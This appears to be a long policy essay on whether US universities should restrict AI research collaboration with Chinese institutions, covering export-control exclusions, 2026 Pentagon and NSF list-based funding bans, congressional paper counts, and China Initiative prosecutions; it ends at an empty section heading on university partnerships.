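# Should US universities restrict AI research collaboration with Chinese institutions?

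## What US rules restrict, and what universities object to

Researchers at US and Chinese universities write papers together, run joint institutes and train one another's students, more so in artificial intelligence (AI) than in most fields. Since about 2018, US policymakers have argued over whether the US side should restrict this work. Members of Congress and security analysts say it helps China's military, and point to military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian universities and companies serve military needs and the military serve civilian ones. University associations, scientists and Asian American groups reply that broad restrictions harm open science, encourage profiling and drive talent away.

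Officials use the term "research security" for measures to keep publicly funded research from being stolen, diverted or steered by a foreign government. Until recently, US agencies relied on case-by-case review, judging the risk of each project and trying to reduce it without barring a partner outright. In 2026 they began moving to list-based bans, which prohibit work with any institution on a government list, whatever the research.

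Collaboration takes several forms, and a rule aimed at one can miss the others entirely. The loosest is the joint paper, in which two researchers share ideas, data or code and publish together, often without a contract or payment. A joint institute is more formal, with a legal agreement, a budget and sometimes a campus in China. Some US professors hold a second appointment at a Chinese university, or belong to a talent programme, through which the Chinese state pays scientists abroad to work in or with China. Chinese bodies also fund research on US campuses. Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026) note in *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations* that Section 117 of the Higher Education Act has long required universities to disclose certain foreign gifts and contracts. Collaboration also includes visiting researchers and students, whose entry depends mostly on visa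 policy.

### Fundamental research and export controls

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They also apply on campus, because explaining a controlled technique to a foreign student in California can count as an export to that student's country. If universities had to follow this rule literally, much ordinary teaching and laboratory work would be subject to licensing.

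The exclusion for fundamental research dates from September 1985, when the Reagan administration, worried about Soviet use of American science, issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive counts scientific and engineering work, whether basic or applied, as fundamental research if researchers would normally publish the results and share them widely. This leaves out proprietary research and industrial development, whose results are ordinarily kept private. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted to the greatest extent possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify the work.

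Current regulations implement that policy through the fundamental research exclusion. The Commerce Department's export rules do not cover technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The State Department's arms regulations have a similar provision for universities. Both exclusions apply only to research results, so using a controlled chip or a company's confidential model weights in a publishable project does not make them free to share. A university that lets a sponsor forbid publication loses the exclusion for that project.

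There is a further limit, and it matters most for the events of 2026. The exclusion frees results from export licensing. It gives nobody a right to federal money. An agency can therefore leave the exclusion alone and still refuse to pay for a joint paper, and this is how the new bans work. (Whether to end the exclusion for AI altogether is a separate dispute.)

### How case-by-case review grew up

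The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, delivered its final report in March 2021. The commission treated the openness of US research as an asset that needed protection. It recommended giving universities better information about risky partners, helping with cybersecurity, coordinating with allies, acting against talent programmes and tightening visa screening.

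Two months earlier, in January 2021, President Trump had signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which told funding agencies to make researchers disclose their appointments, other sources of support and any part in foreign talent programmes. Institutions receiving more than $50 million a year in federal science funding had to set up research security programmes covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. These rules did not forbid collaboration with Chinese partners. The rationale was that agencies cannot weigh conflicts of interest they do not know about. Meanwhile, the Justice Department was prosecuting some academics under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022.

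The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, was advised by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. In 2019 JASON found that foreign influence was a real problem of uncertain size. It said universities could deal with most of it as a matter of research integrity, because undisclosed conflicts are a breach whoever the other party is. The group supported NSDD-189 and advised against new controls on fundamental research. In 2024 it advised NSF to assess projects for sensitivity one by one, because a list of sensitive fields would be too broad and would soon be out of date.

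Congress tightened the rules in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The act bars members of "malign" foreign talent recruitment programmes from federally funded research projects and requires applicants for federal research funding to complete research-security training. It defines a malign programme by both its sponsor and its terms, such as a duty to hand over intellectual property or hide the arrangement. The definition excludes publishing, speaking at conferences, open and reciprocal exchange, and advising students.

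The act also directed NSF to set up a body for universities to share information about risks. NSF launched it in 2024 as the SECURE Center, led by the University of Washington. That year it also announced the TRUST framework (Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency), a process for reviewing individual proposals, starting with those in quantum science. TRUST reviewers look at a researcher's current appointments and support, whether earlier disclosures were complete, and foreseeable national-security uses of the work. If they find a problem, the usual response is mitigation, such as the researcher giving up an appointment or the team changing who can see what.

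Government lists already served as warnings in this system. UNLV's *Restricted Parties* guidance tells researchers that agencies consult the lists during risk reviews and may freeze an award or require specific mitigation. *Collaborations with Institutions on the Federal Restricted Parties List* (2024), a university memorandum, notes that the government applies a "presumption of denial" to export licences for some listed organisations, whereas the Pentagon's own lists identified institutions whose involvement officials would consider when assessing a funding request.

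### The Pentagon turns a warning into a ban

The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, acted first. Under Section 1286 of the fiscal 2019 defence act, it keeps a list of foreign research institutions that it says engage in problematic activity. The list now has about 130 names, 88 of them Chinese. In July 2026 the department added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading universities.

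The Pentagon no longer funds fundamental research that involves a Section 1286 institution. Braverman and colleagues write that Section 238 of the fiscal 2025 defence act and Section 215 of the fiscal 2026 act reinforce this restriction.

Silverado, a Washington policy group, describes the rule as a ban on collaboration by any university that takes Pentagon money, while Braverman and colleagues describe it as limits on funding certain collaborations or researchers. The second description fits a funding rule better, though the Pentagon's next step applied to much more than its own grants.

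On August 17 it announced that it had ordered about 30 universities to review all their academic, financial and research ties with Section 1286 institutions, and with organisations linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes (Chinese state-backed language and culture centres). To be eligible for future research funding, the universities had to report their findings and plans by August 31, including plans to end problematic partnerships "where appropriate".

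### NSF's notice and the budget office's rule

NSF had followed on July 8 with a letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. A restricted entity is an organisation on a US government list that limits dealings with it on security or foreign-policy grounds. The planned policy would bar researchers from using NSF money for research in collaboration with such an entity or its employees. Senior researchers on an award could not hold a position with a restricted entity or take research support from it while the award lasts. They and their university would have to certify compliance when they apply.

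Ohio State University counts 12 lists in the letter's Appendix A. According to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the lists belong to the Pentagon (the Section 1286 list and the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies); the Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security departments; the Federal Communications Commission; and Customs and Border Protection.

Sources disagree about how much of Chinese academia the ban covers. A news report quoted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* said it covers "nearly all Chinese research institutions" and mentioned hundreds of leading universities, laboratories and other bodies. The American Institute of Physics's *The Week of July 13, 2026* describes lists that include many Chinese companies. RPI's *General Research Security Requirements* stress that country of origin alone does not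 trigger the ban, and name Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology among the listed institutions. China has about 3,000 higher-education institutions, so "nearly all" cannot be right as a count of them, though it may be closer to right for the research universities that Americans work with.

On May 29, the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed a broader rule. It would stop federal award money from supporting collaboration with whole countries, including China and any other country the government treats as a foreign adversary (Zhang, 2026, *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*). Exceptions would need a statute or a political appointee's decision. The nearest precedent, the Wolf Amendment, restricts only NASA and the White House science office, and only their bilateral work with China.

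NSF at first wrote parts of that proposal into its new grant guidance, but its second draft, dated October 28, no longer follows the budget office's unfinished rule. According to FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, NSF dropped the refusal to pay publication costs and removed "changes in priorities" as a stated ground for ending a grant. It kept the restricted-entity ban, tied to named lists, and the protection for international conferences and open exchanges. FASEB welcomed those limits. On December 4, McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that others were still warning that the restrictions, which were then still a proposal, would complicate compliance and discourage useful work.

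The budget office's rule is temporarily on hold. According to the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), Section 157 of the stopgap spending law that Congress passed in September forbids the office to issue the rule or a similar one through December 11. The block lapses then unless Congress renews it.

### One paper, two partners, three sources of money

Suppose a US professor writes a paper on image recognition with a colleague at Shanghai Jiao Tong, and a similar one with a colleague at a Chinese university that is not on any list. Both teams intend to publish everything. The results qualify as fundamental research in both cases, so whether US rules restrict the work depends mostly on the funding.

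A Pentagon grant would rule out the Shanghai Jiao Tong paper. The other paper would remain possible, subject to disclosure and the department's risk review. The date also matters, because Shanghai Jiao Tong was not on the list before July 2026.

If the professor has an NSF grant, the ban does not yet apply to either paper. Once it takes effect, it will probably rule out the first. RPI tells its researchers to assume that co-authoring a paper from NSF-funded work counts as collaboration, and the University of Kentucky reports that NSF has indicated the ban may affect co-authorship. The second paper would still be allowed, as long as the colleague has no post at a listed institution. If the budget office's rule became final as proposed, federal grants could not support either paper without an exception.

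None of these funding bans stops either paper if the money is private. Export controls still cover any restricted equipment or confidential technology the team shares, and sanctions law still applies. If the professor also holds an NSF award, the planned policy would let them write a truly separate paper with Shanghai Jiao Tong but not take a salary or research support from it. Separation may be hard to prove if the two projects share a student or computing cluster. Zhang reports that a bill Representative John Moolenaar introduced in May would remove this option by barring researchers with federal grants from working with any listed entity.

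### What the universities object to

The three main university voices object to different things. The University of California (2026), which received 6,034 NSF awards worth about $2.79 billion in fiscal years 2021 to 2025, challenged the restricted-entity ban directly. It supports targeted measures against documented risks, but pointed out that NSF had not defined "collaboration", "employee" or "research support", and that the lists of restricted entities may change in the middle of a multi-year award. The lists also name organisations but not the people who work there, so a university cannot reliably check a co-author against them. California asked for a standard of reasonable diligence, protection for work already approved, and restrictions tied to specific security risks.

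Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, a law firm's analysis, warns that a knowingly or recklessly false certification could bring liability under the False Claims Act. Because the rules are vague, a cautious university may respond to this risk by refusing joint papers that NSF would have allowed.

In an August letter with two dozen other associations, the American Council on Education (2026) objected that NSF's first draft defined malign talent programmes more broadly than the CHIPS Act does. The Association of American Universities, whose letter appears in Northwestern University's *Comments on U.S. National Science Foundation Proposal/Award Information* (2026), made the same objection and added that universities should not have to certify facts known only to individual researchers. Neither letter addressed the list ban,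 though the Association of American Universities warned NSF not to take silence as agreement. NSF's October draft partly addressed the complaint about definitions, and FASEB credits it with adopting statutory ones.

The remaining disagreement is whether to judge the partner or the science. NSF says the government has already found that these entities' behaviour warrants restrictions, and that mitigation on projects involving them "is not sufficient". One argument for this position is that mitigation can change a project's staffing or access, but not what a partner institution does with what it learns. Another is that a shared list spares each agency from inventing its own test. NSF also cites consistency with the Pentagon and a lighter administrative burden.

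A listing is weak grounds for banning all joint research with a university. UCSF notes that the government created these lists under different laws and for different purposes, so listings vary in how well they indicate whether a given paper is dangerous. A list-based ban would stop a medical imaging project with Shanghai Jiao Tong but would not, by itself, stop a drone swarm project with an unlisted university.

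## Evidence from publication and funding records: military links and the risk in AI research

Much of the congressional case for a ban relies on counts of scientific papers. The House Select Committee on China has published several of these counts since 2024, and its chairman, Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan, has used them to argue for a law covering every federal agency.

### How the committee counts papers

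For *CCP on the Quad* (2024), majority staff from the Select Committee and the House education committee found 8,829 papers published between 2014 and 2024 that credited Pentagon funding and had at least one author at a Chinese institution, usually a university. In more than 2,000 of these, a Chinese co-author belonged to what the staff call China's defence research and industrial base. The yearly number peaked in 2018 and has fallen since. Similar searches returned more than 30,000 papers with NSF funding and more than 70,000 with funding from any part of the US government.

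The staff classed 695 of the Pentagon-funded papers, about 8%, as AI and autonomy. That may be too low, since some AI work probably ended up under advanced computing and software (483 papers) or control and systems engineering (206). A bigger problem is that the staff sorted all 8,829 papers, including 1,759 in biology and biotechnology, into 16 categories labelled strategic technologies, so the categories do not separate sensitive research from harmless research. In a small sample, the staff found papers on explosives, underwater target tracking, radar and drone networks, but they do not estimate how common such papers are in the whole set.

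*Fox in the Henhouse*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in September 2025, covers a shorter period, from June 2023 to June 2025. Investigators found about 1,400 papers that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and had Chinese partners, over 700 of them defence-linked. They used Dimensions, a commercial research database, and then searched Chinese-language sources for the co-authors' other posts, talent-programme memberships and military projects. In December 2025 the committee applied the same approach to the Energy Department in *Containment Breach* and found about 4,350 papers, about 2,200 of them defence-linked.

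Some of these figures vary between sources. The House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), a press release for *Fox in the Henhouse*, puts the number of defence-linked papers at about 800. The Independent reported some 700 defence grants worth more than $2.5 billion, whereas the committee's own text gives over 300 grants. The dollar figure is also easy to misread because it counts the full value of each grant, and a grant can pay for many papers that have no Chinese author.

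### What "military-linked" means

*Fox in the Henhouse* reports that "just over 50%" of the 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers with a Chinese partner, or just over 700, had a partner in China's defence base. This percentage describes which Chinese institutions Americans work with. It leaves out Pentagon-funded research without a Chinese partner, so it doesn't measure how much US defence research involves China.

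The definition of a military link matters even more. The Select Committee counts the organs of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), state arms conglomerates, the security services and laboratories with a defence designation. It also counts the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with deep roots in the arms industry, and a similar group for ordnance. Finally, it counts the roughly 60 universities that SASTIND, the state agency for defence science and industry, helps to supervise. These include Tsinghua, Peking, Zhejiang and Shanghai Jiao Tong, which are among China's strongest in AI.

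In *CCP on the Quad*, the committee's staff sort these institutions into tiers, with military academies at the top, the Seven Sons next and the SASTIND universities third. They write that as many as half of the Seven Sons' PhD graduates go on to work in China's defence sector. But the count ignores the tiers, so a Tsinghua paper on machine translation counts the same as a paper on radar from the PLA's National University of Defence Technology.

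Outside analysts have examined military links at Chinese universities in more detail. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, launched its China Defence Universities Tracker in 2019, partly with US government money. The Select Committee describes it as a public database that uses Chinese-language sources to assess the risk of working with each institution. Kharon, a research firm, reported that a national laboratory in Shanghai Jiao Tong's materials school had worked on hypersonic weapons, and that at least five of the university's schools hold licences recognising their "military quality" research and products. Kharon's findings are much better evidence of a military link than the name of a supervising agency. They also identify the particular schools and laboratories involved, which can't be learned from a listing of the whole university.

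The Center for Research Security & Integrity (2026), a US research group, counted joint papers by laboratory. California Insider's *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds* reports that the group found nearly 1,800 papers from January 2019 to July 2025 that US researchers wrote with Chinese defence laboratories, on subjects that included AI. About a third credited federal funding. The count is not a fully independent check on Congress's findings, because the group's founder, Jeff Stoff, supplied data for the congressional report *Fox in the Henhouse*.

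| Source | Period | US papers covered | With any Chinese co-author | Military-linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CCP on the Quad* | 2014–2024 | Pentagon-funded | 8,829 | over 2,000 |
| Naval Criminal Investigative Service, cited in *CCP on the Quad* | 2019–2024 | Pentagon-funded | 5,000 | over 2,500 |
| *Fox in the Henhouse* | June 2023–June 2025 | Pentagon-funded | about 1,400 | over 700 |
| *Containment Breach* | June 2023–June 2025 | Energy Department-funded | about 4,350 | about 2,200 |
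| Center for Research Security & Integrity | January 2019–July 2025 | any funding | not counted | nearly 1,800 |

Counting papers by laboratory gives about 90 federally funded papers a year across all agencies, while counting by university gives more than 350 a year for the Pentagon alone. The comparison is rough because the databases differ and authors do not always name their laboratory. Still, most of the papers the committee calls defence-linked seem to qualify only because it treats whole universities as military partners.

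*A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers authors who work at Pentagon laboratories and research centres, rather than professors with Pentagon grants. According to CSET's *Key Takeaways*, these authors wrote few papers with the Seven Sons throughout the 11 years studied, and notably fewer since 2019. If both sets of figures are right, most of the contact is through universities, where the Pentagon has less control over who works with whom.

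### The bill and the longer list

Moolenaar's remedy is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026). The discussion draft of May 13 would forbid using federal research money to collaborate with an entity on a government restricted list, or with an individual "associated with" such an entity. It names 14 lists and adds any similar list that the president or certain cabinet secretaries designate. Collaboration includes co-authorship, data sharing and joint supervision of students. Agency heads could grant waivers case by case, for national security or an essential purpose they could not otherwise achieve, and would have to notify Congress within 30 days.

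The draft is narrower than Zhang's account of the bill. It restricts the use of federal funds and defines collaboration as activity "conducted as part of a federally funded research award", so a professor with a federal grant could still write a separate, privately funded paper with a listed university. Moolenaar's 2025 bill, the SAFE Research Act, would have gone further by denying federal science funding to the researchers themselves.

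The Pentagon has already moved towards the broader standard. In *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026), the House Select Committee on China welcomed a policy, reported in April, that bars collaboration under fundamental research awards with any entity on a US restricted list, not just the Section 1286 list. In the committee's *Pentagon Right to Order National Security Audits of Federally-Funded Research at Universities* (2026), Chairman Moolenaar backed the August audits, and the committee urged Congress to make one standard binding on all agencies.

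The scope of such a standard depends on the lists, and Moolenaar wants them longer. AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026) reported that in October he asked the Pentagon to add 58 universities and 62 laboratories to the Section 1286 list. Several of them, including Tsinghua, work on AI, semiconductors or quantum computing. If the Pentagon added them all, the number of Chinese names on the list would rise from 88 to 208.

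### What a shared byline can show

A joint byline is good evidence that people worked together, but it does not show who contributed what or whether they shared anything beyond the published text.

One case in *Fox in the Henhouse* shows how much the committee has to infer. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State wrote a 2025 paper with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang, one of the Seven Sons. The paper was about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of how to choose a series of actions when the results are uncertain. It was funded by a Navy grant for planning missions by swarms of autonomous systems, and the committee points to uses in electronic warfare and cyber defence. Those uses are real, but the same mathematics is also used to run warehouses and teach programs to play games. The case for a military benefit therefore rests mainly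 on the grant's title and Beihang's record, which is serious, because the paper itself adds little.

The consultancy Strategy Risks and the Human Rights Foundation make a similar argument about surveillance in a study of two Chinese AI laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The laboratories published 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, about 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025). The 3,000 papers include those with co-authors from any foreign country, so the figure does not measure American involvement. A senior scientist from CETC, a state electronics group under US sanctions, has run the Shanghai institute since 2020. One paper, written with Carnegie Mellon researchers and funded by NSF and the Office of Naval Research, dealt with tracking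 many objects at once in video, which both police cameras and self-driving cars need to do. The two organizations concede that the risk comes from the laboratories' ties to the state and not from "the scientific framing of the projects".

*CCP on the Quad* argues that research produces practical know-how that is not published. This matters because a ban would achieve little if China gained only the finished paper, which the PLA can download. In AI, such know-how could include which experiments failed, how to clean the data or how to keep a large training run stable. Students learn these things by working beside people who already know them. The argument is plausible, but paper counts cannot test it, because a year in a shared laboratory and a brief exchange of emails can each produce one joint paper. The counts may also leave out some collaboration entirely, since the naval investigators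 concluded that most of it goes unreported or misreported.

The committee's best evidence about know-how in AI is the career of a computer scientist whom the staff call Researcher 2. He taught at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from 2002 to 2020 and received at least $30 million in federal grants over three decades. During that time he joined several Chinese talent programmes and founded a company that moved to China. He returned to China full-time in 2020 and set up the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. More than 30 scientists trained at leading US and British universities have joined the institute, many of them from his UCLA group. Its staff have co-authored at least seven recent papers with US defence funding.

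Expertise did transfer, mostly because people moved. A ban on joint papers would have stopped some of the later contact if the institute had been listed, but it would not have kept him in Los Angeles. The staff seem to recognise this, because they also want Congress to restrict whom funded researchers may work with on the same subject after a grant ends.

### Does Chinese technology still depend on US science?

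Restrictions can slow China only if China still needs what they withhold. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) tested this with 6.7 million Chinese invention patents. They translated the titles and abstracts into English, picked out scientific phrases and looked for earlier papers containing them. They calculated what share of the matching papers came from each country.

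China's share rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, while the US share fell from 32% to 17%, with China overtaking the US in 2021. In AI, too, the phrases in Chinese patents now match more Chinese papers than American ones. The US still leads narrowly in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing.

A phrase can appear in many Chinese papers and still have originated in the US, so the researchers also traced where each one first appeared. Among phrases more than ten years old when the patent application was filed, 41% came from the US and 3% from China. Among newer phrases, 12% came from the US and 46% from China. Most phrases in the patents are old, so Chinese inventors still build on a large stock of American ideas, but those ideas spread long ago and new restrictions cannot reverse that.

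The study is useful evidence against the belief that China's progress depends on access to current US science, but its method has weaknesses. It measures shared vocabulary, so a country that publishes more papers will tend to score higher whether or not inventors read them. It assigns each paper to the country of its last author, so a joint US–Chinese paper led from Beijing counts as Chinese. It also uses only journal articles, whereas AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. And patents provide little information about weapons programmes. The trend is large enough to hold despite some of these problems, but the AI result deserves less confidence than the overall one.

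### Should the fundamental research exclusion still cover AI?

The House Select Committee on the CCP finds the fundamental research exclusion, which the funding bans leave in place, inconsistent with other export rules. Tianjin University is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so Americans need a licence to send it certain technology. Yet *CCP on the Quad* points out that a US professor may help the same university develop something more advanced, as long as the professor intends to publish the work. The committee's *From Ph.D. to PLA* adds that "fundamental" describes only this intention and does not mean that the work is safe. The argument is stronger for AI, because a published method can become working software very quickly.

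Opponents of ending the exclusion can reply that a licence rule would affect many people besides Chinese partners, including foreign students in American laboratories. AI also has no clear boundary, since biologists and linguists now use it every day, so a rule for the whole field would be broad in the way JASON warned NSF about. The government can also already classify dangerous projects.

Ending the exclusion might also do less than its supporters expect. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that work outside the exclusion does not automatically need a licence; whether it does depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the intended use. Unless the Commerce Department also wrote new controls on AI methods, the change would probably affect partners on the Entity List most,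 and the funding bans already target those partners.

So far, officials and legislators have worked around the exclusion. *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*, from the House Select Committee on China, describes a December 9, 2025 memo that stopped fundamental research awards to listed Chinese military companies and called for automated vetting. Mayer Brown points to a pending bill, the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, which would deny federal money for fundamental research with any Chinese university that supports national defence. Congress did not adopt another proposal, which would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left their jobs. None of these measures changes the export rule or singles out AI. For now the case for ending the exclusion is weak, because a funding condition can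 exclude a risky partner without requiring licences for ordinary teaching.

### Which AI safety research can rivals share?

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, tend to assess collaboration topic by topic. For example, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, assesses whether joint work in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It identifies two suitable areas, which are verification (ways to check a rival's claims about its AI systems) and shared protocols for safe practice.

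The same criteria count against other safety work. To test whether a model can help someone design a pathogen or break into a network, researchers have to draw out that ability and record how they did it. Sharing the general form of such a test may be harmless, but sharing the prompts and results could transfer the capability. Methods for making a model follow instructions more reliably are harder to classify, because they also make the model more useful as a product and perhaps as a weapon.

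Chinese and Western scientists have jointly endorsed cooperation on these problems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) grew out of a conference that included both, and identifies areas where even competitors gain from sharing results. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, signed a statement in Shanghai calling for red lines on AI behaviour that countries could verify. On security, Chen and Esposito argue that when two research communities separate, each country sees less of what the other is building.

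A list-based ban could cut off some of these scientists. Yao works at Tsinghua, as do Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped write the Singapore document. If the Pentagon adds Tsinghua to its list, US researchers could not use Pentagon grants to study verification with these three, and NSF's planned policy would rule out NSF grants too. Moolenaar's draft bill would at least let an agency head waive the ban for such a project.

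## Evidence from cases: prosecutions, joint institutes and a conference ban

Publication records cannot show whether anyone lied about a collaboration or handed over a secret. Prosecutors have to prove such things, so court cases give much more detail about what individual scientists did. But the cases cover very few people, and the best-known defendants worked on chemistry, nanotechnology and heat transfer rather than AI.

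### The China Initiative in numbers

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. The administration believed that Beijing was using students and researchers to take American technology, so universities became one of the initiative's main targets. In 2020, FBI Director Christopher Wray said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours.

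The exact number of prosecutions under the initiative is unknown because the Justice Department never defined which cases counted. According to The Wire China, an investigation by MIT Technology Review found that prosecutors had indicted some 20 US-based academics in the first three years and charged only one with stealing secrets. MIT Technology Review's reporters identified 77 cases, of which 23 concerned research integrity, mostly failures to disclose Chinese posts or money. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Two days after the reporters sent questions to the department, it heavily revised its public list of cases. A former official thought that some entries, such as one about a turtle-smuggling ring, might have been included by mistake.

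Bloomberg News analysed the 50 indictments on the department's web page in 2021 and found a similar pattern. The largest group, 38%, accused academics of hiding ties to Chinese institutions. About a fifth concerned economic espionage, and only three alleged that secrets had reached Chinese agents. Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney in Boston, said that espionage cases take longer to investigate than disclosure cases. That may help explain why an early count included fewer espionage cases, but it does not explain why nearly half of the disclosure cases had already collapsed.

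Accounts of the outcomes differ. Elizabeth Rowe, a legal scholar, wrote in the *William & Mary Law Review* that almost all the professors she studied had a criminal conviction. Totals depend on the date and on whom the analyst includes, which may explain the apparent conflict with Bloomberg's count. A guilty plea to one false statement also counts as a conviction, even if prosecutors drop every other charge. Rowe agrees with the critics that officials called these professors spies but charged none of them with economic espionage.

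### Four professors

The case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was the China Initiative's most embarrassing failure. In January 2021 prosecutors accused him of concealing Chinese contracts, appointments and awards from the Energy Department, which funded his research. They also cited $25 million from a university in Shenzhen, but MIT's president replied that the money was part of a contract between the two universities, not a payment to Chen. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, after Energy Department officials told them that Chen had no duty to disclose the posts in question.

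Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee was the first academic to go on trial. The government said he had hidden a Chinese appointment to get around the Wolf Amendment's limits on NASA's work with China. FBI agents watched him for 21 months and found no evidence of espionage, and the lead agent admitted using false information. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu, ruling that no rational jury could find a scheme to defraud NASA. The university fired Hu in 2020 and reinstated him in 2022.

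The case of Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, shows that a scientist can leave something off a form without committing a federal crime. In April 2022 a jury convicted him of fraud and of making a false statement on a university form about outside work. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions. In 2024 an appeals court reversed the false-statement conviction because the government had not shown that the statement could have affected any federal funding decision.

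The prosecutors' best example is Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry. He had a contract with Wuhan University of Technology worth up to $50,000 a month. He misled federal investigators about his part in a Chinese talent programme and left Chinese income off his tax returns. A jury convicted him on all six counts in December 2021, and he served two days in jail and six months of home confinement. The government never accused him of passing on secrets. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen.

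### Why the initiative ended, and the attempts to revive it

In September 2021, 177 Stanford professors wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland asking him to end the China Initiative, and hundreds of colleagues at Berkeley, Princeton, Temple and elsewhere later signed the letter. Opponents said that the Justice Department was arresting scientists over routine paperwork. Jeremy Wu of APA Justice, a group that campaigns for fair treatment of Asian American scientists, objected that because the department had not defined a China Initiative case, officials could present the figures to suit their own account. The Committee of 100 (2021), an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, argued that the harm went beyond the people charged, because a country that seems to discriminate becomes less attractive to immigrants of every background.

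Supporters of the prosecutions argue with good reason that the paperwork matters, because case-by-case review depends on truthful disclosure and honest applicants lose money to dishonest ones. Even *Scientists as spies*, a study of life-science cases that found only one confirmed instance of economic espionage, says that the FBI's cases "demonstrate a clear problem with disclosure". The dispute is about when a lapse deserves a prison sentence and when a university or funding agency should deal with it.

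On February 23, 2022, Matthew Olsen, who led the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*. He maintained that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's work and said that China still stood apart from other hostile states. He did not concede that prosecutors had been biased, but he said the initiative's label had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to cases involving China or viewed people with Chinese ties differently. He said this perception also damaged security, because the department needs the trust of communities that Beijing targets.

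Olsen also set a higher standard for prosecuting academics. His division would supervise the cases and look for evidence of intent, materiality and a connection to national or economic security. Civil or administrative penalties might be enough in place of charges, and a scientist who voluntarily corrected an old disclosure would be less likely to be prosecuted. Under those tests, the cases against Chen and Hu would probably never have reached a court, while Lieber's still might have.

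Republicans have tried to bring back the China Initiative. The House passed two bills in September 2024 that critics described as a revival. It later considered another proposal, which was opposed by civil rights organisations including the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group of academics formed in 2021. Lawmakers abandoned that proposal in January 2026. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Chen, says investigations have still increased since 2025, and he now speaks of a "China Initiative 2.0". Clay Zhu, a lawyer in California, says the government now relies more on civil action, which attracts less publicity.

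Some recent cases have still been criminal. Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, spent four months in detention on allegations that he had smuggled samples of *E. coli* bacteria and concealed his Communist Party membership. He accepted a plea deal in April 2026, and the court ordered his deportation. His colleagues say he had obtained the samples in a routine way. Much as in 2021, the two sides disagree over whether the conduct was a deliberate breach or a customs paperwork problem.

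### How much theft do prosecutions miss?

Few convictions could mean that there is little theft on campus, or that investigators rarely catch it. A study of economic espionage cases by the lawyer Andrew Kim, sponsored by the Committee of 100, found that only 3% involved university workers, according to MIT Technology Review. Technology companies (23%) and manufacturers (21%) were far more common targets. The study concluded that the government was looking for spies where it was least likely to find them. That is a fair criticism of where the FBI spent its time, but the 3% figure is weaker as a measure of risk, because the Economic Espionage Act protects trade secrets and a university that publishes its research has few trade secrets to steal.

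Stoff (2025), whose research group counted papers written with Chinese defence laboratories, told the Senate that most of the threat falls outside criminal cases. In his view, China often gains from American research without espionage, especially from early-stage research, which the government hardly regulates. If he is right, convictions are a poor measure of how much China learns. But much of what worries him would then be legal, so he cannot use the prosecutions to prove it.

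Court records also don't show how many people were wrongly suspected. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, examined about 250 scientists, most of them Asian, over undisclosed foreign ties. More than 100 lost their jobs, but very few faced criminal charges. Some had broken the rules and others say they had not, but without trials, outsiders can't easily tell who did. The famous cases are a poor sample too. People know Hu and Chen because the government's cases against them failed so badly, and Lieber because he was one of the world's most eminent chemists.

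### Universities close their partnerships

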